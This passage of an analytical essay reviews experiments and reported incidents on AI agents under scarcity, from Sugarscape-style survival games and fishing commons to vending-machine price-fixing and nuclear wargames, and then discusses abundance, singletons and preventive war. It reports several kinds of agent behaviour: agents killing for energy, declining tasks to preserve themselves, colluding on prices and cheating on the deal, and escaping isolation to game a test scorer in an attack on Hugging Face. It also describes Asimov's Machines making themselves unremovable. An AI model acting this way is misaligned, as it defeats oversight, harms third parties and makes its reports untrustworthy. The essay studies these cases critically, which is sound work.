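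Perolat and colleagues call such a territory "privatized", but it is possession rather than property, because the other agents stayed out to avoid the beam and recognised no claim. The agent with the territory still looked after its apples. It had no attachment to them, but it could expect to collect tomorrow's apples itself, and that incentive is one of the main economic arguments for ownership.

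### Nothing to eat

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models on a 30 by 30 grid based on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that gather food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to produce offspring, and gained 50 from a square with food. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could send messages, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The agents' instructions included these rules but no goal, not even survival.

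When there was food on the grid, only some models attacked at all. In runs of 1,000 steps with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents concentrated on reproducing and shared little. In one layout with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stayed put once they had plenty, which resembles Simon's satisficing. GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same rules.

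To create extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the instructions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
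|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o was the only one of the eight models whose attack rate passed 80%, and five never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami write that rates passed 80% "in the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely peaceful in this test, even though they class both among the larger models and conclude that larger models are more aggressive. In many trials the two agents kept looking for food together until both starved.

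The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. If so, even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. A model that attacks in a quarter of such situations could also plausibly make no attacks in six trials.

The extra sentence changed none of the payoffs. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" may mean that its original aggression reflected a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested, and that the extra sentence changed the story from a survival drama to a game. A stable drive should be harder to switch off with one sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate did not change, so this explanation may not fit every model.

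Masumori and Ikegami found that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference. But other cues remained, such as the statement that an agent without energy would "die", a list of its descendants and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". Nobody told the agents to survive, but much of this vocabulary comes from stories in which characters try to. One agent apologised before it attacked: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The researchers think the models absorbed ways of reasoning about survival from human text.

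A second objection is that the game made killing too attractive. In the bargaining model, two sides can settle because fighting would damage both. Here the rules listed no penalty for attacking, and the killer took its victim's energy. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps on its own energy and about 40 with the other's. No division of their combined 40 units could keep both alive for 40 steps. The test therefore measured whether agents would hold back from killing, and showed little about whether they could negotiate.

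The journalist Morris (2025) makes a broader version of this objection in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*. People are *heterotrophs*, organisms that live by consuming other organisms, whereas a machine that runs on sunlight would have more in common with a plant. Morris argues that people design and train AI with their own way of life in mind, which skews it towards competition in which one side gains only what the other loses. A world where agents get energy by killing one another is a fairly exact example of what she means, though her argument isn't about this experiment.

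Plants can compete for energy without eating each other. A beech that grows above its neighbours takes their light, and two data centres can similarly compete for one power line. Changing how agents get their energy would remove the reward for killing, but agents would still compete. The design of the game also can't explain why GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4.1 didn't under the same rules.

Masumori and Ikegami also asked agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When told that they would have to cross poison and would "die soon", GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. The researchers read the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have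 a reason to hesitate, because it couldn't bring the treasure back if it died on the way. A better test would guarantee that the treasure arrived even if the agent died.

### Fishing from the same lake

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents have no weapons but can still ruin one another. Language-model agents fish from a shared lake for up to twelve rounds and can talk between catches. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units remain.

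Five agents can therefore take 10 units each, leave 50 and find 100 again the next round. Over twelve rounds each would catch 120. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything more. A smaller excess can also empty the lake, only more slowly. If one agent takes 20 once while the others take 10, the lake recovers only to 80. If everyone then goes back to taking 10, it falls to 60, then to 20, and is empty in the fourth round. To bring the lake back to 100, the group would have to catch 20 units less than usual in the second round, twice the extra 10 that one agent took.

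*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models Piatti's team tested kept the shared resource going, and that the rest failed mainly because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. Even a selfish agent would have left more fish if it had foreseen those effects, so greed alone does not explain the collapse. The same paper cites work by Willis and colleagues in which agents did better when the researchers had them explicitly consider future consequences.

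Better reasoning may not be enough, though. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. An agent that fully understands the lake may still expect its neighbours to overfish, and so decide to take its share before the fish run out.

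The agents also want fish because the task tells them to. In the version of GovSim that *Theory of Scene* uses, the instructions tell each agent to maximise its own harvest over the long run. GovSim can therefore show how well agents manage a rivalry they have been given, but not whether they would want the fish without being told to.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds something close to politics. Five agents decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish from one agent to another or expel an agent. In one setting the lake can feed all five with nothing to spare, and in another it can't feed them all.

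When the lake could not support everyone, the agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them. They raised ethical concerns throughout, even when a law would have saved the rest of the group. Some agents did sacrifice others or themselves, and the researchers could make this more or less likely. However, the agents usually behaved in almost the opposite way to GPT-4o in the starvation test.

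Refusing to expel anyone is peaceful but can be disastrous. Suppose each agent needs 12 units a round and the lake can supply 50. The lake can feed four agents indefinitely, but five need 60 units, and it collapses. The agents then face Powell's problem of a prize that can't be divided, because there are only four places for five agents, though they could draw lots. The refusal to expel anyone could be another imitation of human text, since people in a lifeboat might also refuse to vote somebody overboard. It would be inconsistent to give that explanation only when models behave badly.

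### A one-cent betrayal

Businesses compete for customers, who are also a scarce resource. Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year. Its tasks include ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

 In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

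Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, as quoted on Reece's blog (2026), all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

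Suppose 300 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three models agree to charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one model charges $2.14 while the others keep the agreement, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Once the others match its price, each makes $64, and each could again earn more by undercutting the others. This is a commitment problem even though no weapons are involved, and courts would not enforce the agreement because price-fixing is generally illegal.

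Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That doesn't show that betrayal failed, since the models may have differed in many other skills. Futurism reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. The contests produced price wars as well.

If the models had kept their agreement, customers would have paid 65 cents above cost for every bottle, while a price war would have brought the price down towards $1.50. Cooperation among AI agents can therefore be collusion against everyone else, and some conflict among them is useful.

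The test scores a model on how profitably it runs the business, so seeking money is part of the task, and no inherited instinct is needed to explain this behaviour. The model may have learned its methods from human text, which contains many descriptions of cartels and of the people who cheated on them, but the task gives it a reason to use those methods. A company that told an agent to maximise profit would give it much the same reason.

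### Twelve hundred agents and a test score

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents and a real victim. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. According to the version of the report published by Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, so about 500 did not.

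*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the reasons that agents gave in their written reasoning. The most common was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other agents wanted answers to particular tasks or access to shared computing infrastructure. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot might break into other machines for the sake of chess, and these agents did so for the sake of a test. None of their reasons resembles hunger or a wish for rank.

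The agents had no dispute with Hugging Face to settle, so this was not a war in the sense used here. They wanted information, and the company was an obstacle to getting it. Hugging Face also had no chance to offer them a deal, so the bargaining model explains little about the case.

The agents cooperated with each other a surprising amount. Much of this was easy because one agent's success did not lower another's score and any number of them could use the same information. But some deliberately ended their own runs to learn something for the others. Mother Jones describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", stalled for a while and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have refused to do.

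The agents might do this because they imitate human writing, which has many stories of comrades who sacrifice themselves for a cause. Training might also explain it. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. If agents that used one another's help scored better, training could have strengthened the habit of seeking it. It is harder to see how reward would teach an agent to fail on purpose, unless the habit of helping spread to cases where helping hurt the helper.

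The investigators' evidence about motives is limited. They had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

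### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the story, the payoffs and the goal independently, perhaps starting with the two-agent starvation test. Half the agents would get the original instructions, and the other half would get the same numbers in neutral language. The neutral version would replace "energy" with "credits", leave out death and descendants, and offer an option to "close the other account and transfer its balance" instead of killing. If models attack because they are imitating survival stories, they should attack less often in the neutral version. The wording should matter little if they are working out what would help them. Testing several wordings of each version would reduce the chance that one odd phrase explains the result.

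The researchers could also make cooperation more rewarding than attacking. Suppose an attack captured 20 units but used up 15, while two agents that worked together could each gain 10. An agent that reasoned well about its own supply would then cooperate. If an agent still attacked, it would be harder to blame a world built for fighting.

Some agents would receive no goal, as in the original study. Others would have a task that needed energy for only one step, a task that needed it throughout, or an instruction to finish with more energy than the other agent. If agents want resources only as a means to their goals, those with the one-step task should stop collecting energy once they have enough. An agent that kept taking energy it could never use would be showing something closer to greed. Neither the arithmetic market nor any of the games above was designed to detect this.

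Two versions of the story, two sets of payoffs and four goals make sixteen combinations. Testing each one a hundred times would require 1,600 runs per model instead of six, but it would make the peaceful results far more informative. If a model never attacked in a hundred trials, its true attack rate would probably be below 3%, whereas six peaceful trials are compatible with a rate of almost 40%.

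Two recent studies include useful controls. *Draining the Energy Commons* includes runs where the resource is abundant and runs where demand just equals supply, so researchers can distinguish overuse caused by scarcity from overuse that happens anyway. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a GovSim team the same underlying model, which prevents one agent from dominating because it is more capable. Researchers could also train agents with no exposure to language, like DeepMind's, on the same payoffs. If those agents learned to attack in the same conditions, the behaviour could be explained without imitation.

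Even this experiment would be less reliable if the model recognised it as an experiment. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" suggests that such a belief can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Researchers could compare the results with records of agents doing ordinary work, such as coding agents that share a company's processors. Those agents sometimes face a real shortage rather than an invented story about starving.

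## Whether AI would end war and property among people

Even an AI that wanted nothing for itself could change what people own and what they fight about. Some people expect machines to produce so much that nobody has to compete. Others hope machines will keep the peace between people who still compete, or give leaders better advice in a crisis.

### Money in 2036

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, predicted in July 2026 that "money won't matter in 2036," according to NDTV. He reasoned that people want money only for what it buys, so they will have no use for it once robots and AI provide more than anyone could consume. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*, reports that he made a similar prediction in June, the week SpaceX's stock-market listing made him the world's first trillionaire.

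Musk expects output to grow faster than the money supply, so that prices fall. But falling prices make money more useful. If a loaf of bread drops from $2 to 2 cents, a dollar buys fifty loaves instead of half a loaf. Money would become pointless only if everything people want were free, and machines can't make more of some of those things.

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose value depends on how many other people have them, or on a scarcity that more production cannot relieve. A quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone can afford to go there, and a degree that everybody holds no longer helps anyone get ahead of other applicants.

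A hundred families might each want one of the ten houses on a lake. If each family earns $3,000 a month and spends $2,000 on food, clothes and other things that machines could make, it can offer at most $1,000 in rent. If those things became free, each family could offer $3,000. The rent would rise towards that figure, and ninety families would still live somewhere else. Machines could build more houses, and perhaps dig another lake, but this lake wouldn't have room for all hundred families.

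Political control is even harder to multiply. Musk holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX. In *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he told The Economist that he wants this control to keep the company to its aim of settling Mars. However rich the world becomes, two people can't each hold most of the votes in one company. Musk told an interviewer that his fortune was just "some percentage ownership in companies that I built". Even if nobody used dollars, the owners of those companies would still decide what the robots make.

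The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He worries that a small elite could prosper while everyone else loses their wages (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Musk proposes a "universal high income", with governments sending people cheques, and says he is willing to pay trillions in tax. The economist Ioana Marinescu doubts that those who gain from AI will agree afterwards to pay for other people's problems.

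Her doubt is hard to dismiss, because workers would have less to bargain with. A strike puts pressure on a factory owner who needs workers, but not on one whose robots do everything. People could still vote for redistribution, and democracies have taxed the rich heavily before, but later governments could stop the payments. A family with its own share of the machines would be more secure, which is a reason to spread property more widely rather than abolish it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved in this direction, from supporting a basic income to advocating "collective ownership".

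### What wars are about

In the same interview, Musk predicted "amazing abundance" within ten years and civil war in Britain within twenty. He blamed the future war on immigrants whose ideas he considers incompatible with Western beliefs. There is little reason to accept the forecast, but it shows that even Musk does not expect abundance to prevent war.

Historical research also gives mixed support to the idea that scarcity causes war. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. The wish for standing, meaning rank or honour, accounted for 58% of the motives, security for 18%, revenge for 10% and material interest for only 7%. Standing is a positional good, since one country can't rise to first place unless another loses it.

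Lebow's percentages depend on judgements about leaders' motives, and many leaders had several. Kalevi Holsti, who catalogued the issues behind wars from 1648 to 1989, found that territory was among the most common. A province can provide grain and coal, but it may also contain a holy city or people whom a neighbouring government regards as its own. Abundance would make the grain and coal less valuable, but it would not remove the other reasons to fight over the province.

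The evidence that abundance prevents war is stronger for civil wars. Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that a country with $1,000 less income per person had about 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They thought this was mainly because poor states have weak police and armies, which makes rebellion easier. If so, wealth helps partly by paying for a stronger government, and free food alone might do less.

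The source of the wealth also matters. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) studied how world coffee and oil prices affected violence in Colombia. When coffee prices fell, violence increased in coffee-growing areas, apparently because lower farm wages made joining an armed group more attractive. When oil prices rose, violence increased in oil-producing areas. Coffee supports many workers, while oil provides revenue that a small armed group can seize.

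An economy run by robots would resemble the oilfields more than the coffee farms. Most of its income would come from data centres, power stations and factories with few employees, and whoever captured them would capture the income. The same factories could make cheap drones. If everyone received a generous share, fewer people might want to join a rebellion, but those who did would stand to gain a great deal by seizing the machines.

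### One ruler for everybody

Thomas Hobbes thought people would fight even if they were not especially greedy. In *Leviathan* (1651), he listed three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust and glory. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, a peaceful farmer may attack his neighbour simply for fear of being attacked first. A ruler who can punish either of them removes that reason to attack. Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", but he meant an institution made of people.

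Hobbes thought property depended on the ruler too. Without one, a man has only what he can get, and only for as long as he can keep it. On this view, a machine that ended war would make property safer from other people. The ruler could still take it, since Hobbes held that a subject's ownership excludes only other subjects.

Isaac Asimov imagined such a ruler in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). By 2052, four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war has disappeared. Then small errors occur, such as a canal falling behind schedule. The world's chief administrator suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the errors themselves to remove the movement's members from their positions. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they have worked out that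 humanity would suffer if people removed them. The administrator is horrified, but Calvin is pleased that all conflicts have become avoidable.

The Machines in the story are benevolent and hurt their opponents as little as they can. But they have made themselves impossible to remove, and people have to take their benevolence on trust.

In 2006 Bostrom named the general idea a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom thought a singleton could avoid wars and arms races, but he warned that if it turned out badly, so would the whole of civilisation.

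A singleton prevents war by concentrating force. Two provinces can't fight a war if neither has an army and a third party, kind or cruel, can stop them both. The danger is that a power this strong can do people more harm than they could do each other. John Locke wrote in 1689 that it would be foolish for people to avoid polecats and foxes by letting a lion eat them.

The danger remains even if bad rulers are no more likely than before. Suppose that any ruler has a 10% chance of being terrible. In a world of fifty equal countries, about five will have terrible rulers, and their people may be able to flee or get help from abroad. With one ruler for the whole world, there is a 10% chance that everybody suffers. The average number of victims is the same, but under a single ruler they have no other country to flee to and no outside help to recover. A terrible ruler can also kill people without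 a war. Stalin's policies starved millions of Ukrainians in 1932 and 1933, when the Soviet Union was at peace.

Musk expects people to have lost control by 2036. He said that if AI surpasses people by more than people surpass chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine people being in charge. Such an AI might stop people from fighting, as a zookeeper can stop chimpanzees, but people's welfare would then depend on the AI.

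Governments would also have to give up their armies before such a ruler could keep the peace. Each would want to know who built the machine and whose goals it served, and a government that distrusted the answer would have a strong reason to stop the others from switching it on.

### A mediator without an army

An AI that only helps people negotiate requires much less trust, because they can ignore its suggestions. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

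This is encouraging evidence about drafting, since human mediators also spend much of their time looking for words everyone can accept. But the participants had no armies or secrets, and nobody had to carry out what the group agreed. A government that expects to win more by fighting won't change its mind because a joint statement is well written.

AI might do more by checking whether governments keep their promises. Oscar Delaney suggests in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to honour a treaty. Suppose one treaty offer in ten is dishonest, and a detector judges 95% of both honest and dishonest offers correctly. Among a thousand offers, it would clear 855 honest ones and 5 dishonest ones, so about 0.6% of the cleared offers would be dishonest. It would also wrongly flag 45 honest offers, almost a third of all those it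 flagged, and each false alarm could wreck a good agreement.

Even a perfect detector would show only what a leader intends today, so it would not solve the commitment problem. It would also miss a weapons programme that the generals had hidden from the leader.

According to The Economist, Musk has proposed a simpler check for AI itself, in which rival laboratories in America and China would examine each new model for a week or two before its release and warn both governments of any dangers. Competitors have the skill to find problems and a reason to report them. But they would inspect only models that a company planned to release. Delaney expects developers to start keeping their most advanced models internal for longer, and those are the models that would worry a rival government most.

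### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Some wars start because leaders are frightened, tired or wrong about their opponents. An AI adviser that never panics and can read every intelligence report might help them avoid such mistakes. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin expect present systems to make them more likely. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they warn that AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

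In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

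In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
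| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, the program had replaced its action with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Jacobs's press article, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly described these replacements, which happened in 86% of games, as the models choosing to go beyond their own reasoning.

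Eight of the thirty available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other reduced its aggression only 18% of the time.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. It would have looked harmless in a safety test that had no deadline. When it knew which turn would be the last, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight.

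The rules of the game explain part of the violence. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. A model that conceded while its opponent held firm would therefore lose territory. Payne's game also gave the two sides no way to agree on a settlement, whereas the bargaining model assumes they have one. The instructions also described one leader as anxious about looking weak and the other as a risk-taker who liked dramatic gestures.

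Payne answers that the models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the setting can't have dictated their choices. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it is a weaker defence of what they had in common, such as never making concessions, because the rules penalised concessions for all three. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, his study is more careful about its caveats than most of the headlines about it.

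### Models that held back

Payne had found much more restraint about six months earlier. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), he gave models choices about border disputes and other international problems, and they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. He suggested that the language of diplomacy led them to act like responsible officials.

A much larger study had more mixed results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 situations written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The questions had no score to maximise and no opponent to beat, which may explain much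 of the difference from Payne's game.

The models were less cooperative about arms control. Two of them, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to join an agreement about 70% of the time. But the models could only accept or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they offered to cooperate on certain conditions. Some of the refusals may have been attempts to bargain.

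The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On about a quarter of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have been more consistent. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though this difference might reflect the countries' real policies rather than a bias.

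Small changes to a wargame's setup can make AI models more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which models took an average of 32 actions per country, of which 0.08 were nuclear. A prompt that made the models reflect on de-escalation cut violent escalation by more than 80% and nuclear actions to zero. Making the models' answers less random reduced violent escalation by a similar amount. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), by contrast, which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models became more aggressive when the researchers primed them with coercion.

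Changing the language can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that could guarantee victory by destroying a defenceless rival. In one version, the country was going to win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 recommended one at least 93% of the time in every language. In a further test with English instructions, Claude recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When it reasoned in Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, although the instructions mentioned neither.

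These results are weak evidence of what the models want. An actor can play Macbeth without wanting the crown. Payne's models had a role, a character and a contest to win, and Touchent's instructions included the detail that the model's leadership expected victory. A stable wish for power or peace should survive translation into Japanese. The changes fit better with a model that continues whatever kind of text its instructions suggest, as GPT-4o seemed to do when researchers called its struggle for survival a game.

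The experiments are more informative about the advice models give. A minister who asks a model what to do will get an answer whether or not the model has goals of its own, and the answer may depend on how an aide phrased the question. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still write the list of options those people choose from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows why models escalate.

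Better advisers would prevent only the wars caused by bad judgement. Two governments with excellent advisers could still go to war because they keep secrets from each other, or because a shift in power makes promises unreliable. A calm and accurate adviser might even tell its government that this year is the best time to attack.

### Attacking before the other side finishes

The race to build advanced AI could create that situation. Delaney argues that the first country to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may gain such a large advantage that nobody can constrain it. He puts the chance of this above 50% if one country develops it alone. That country could promise beforehand to respect its neighbours and share its wealth, but nobody could enforce the promise. Its rivals might therefore attack while they still could. In *Superintelligence Strategy*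 (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expect rivals to consider sabotage, such as cyberattacks on AI projects, as well as bombing.

How dangerous this is depends on what governments believe about the advantage and on how much they fear a war. Imagine two equally strong countries that share a prize worth 100. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything but loses 30 in the fighting, so it can expect 20. If it waits, there is a probability d that A gains a decisive advantage and takes everything. Otherwise B keeps its 50. Attacking is better for B if

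20 > 50(1 − d)

which is true when d is above 60%. If the war would probably be nuclear and cost B 45 instead of 30, d would have to exceed 90%. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore makes a preventive attack less attractive, but not if B expects the new AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless.

One reader of Delaney's essay, who had studied the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. In the example, waiting would then be worth at least 45 to B, far more than going to war. The reader argued that even a superintelligence would struggle to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate, that defences against drone swarms are possible, and that governments would probably doubt that superintelligence would bring such an advantage. This last point may matter most for peace, because governments act on the advantage they expect. An exaggerated fear of superintelligence could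 therefore start a war even if the real advantage were too small to justify one.

Another reader expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product. Its military uses would spread gradually, as those of computers did, so rivals would never reach a point where they had to act. Gradual change makes preventive war less likely, as Powell's rule implies. But a company could also make its biggest advance in secret, and a rival that discovered it late would face the whole shift in power at once.

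Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk, but could increase it if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared. He also suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. If foreign governments could rely on that refusal, they would have less to fear from losing the race. They might even welcome the outcome, because a modest share of a vastly richer world could be worth more to them than a half share of the present one. But the country that owned the AI could retrain it once the danger of attack had passed, so its rivals would need some way to check every later version.
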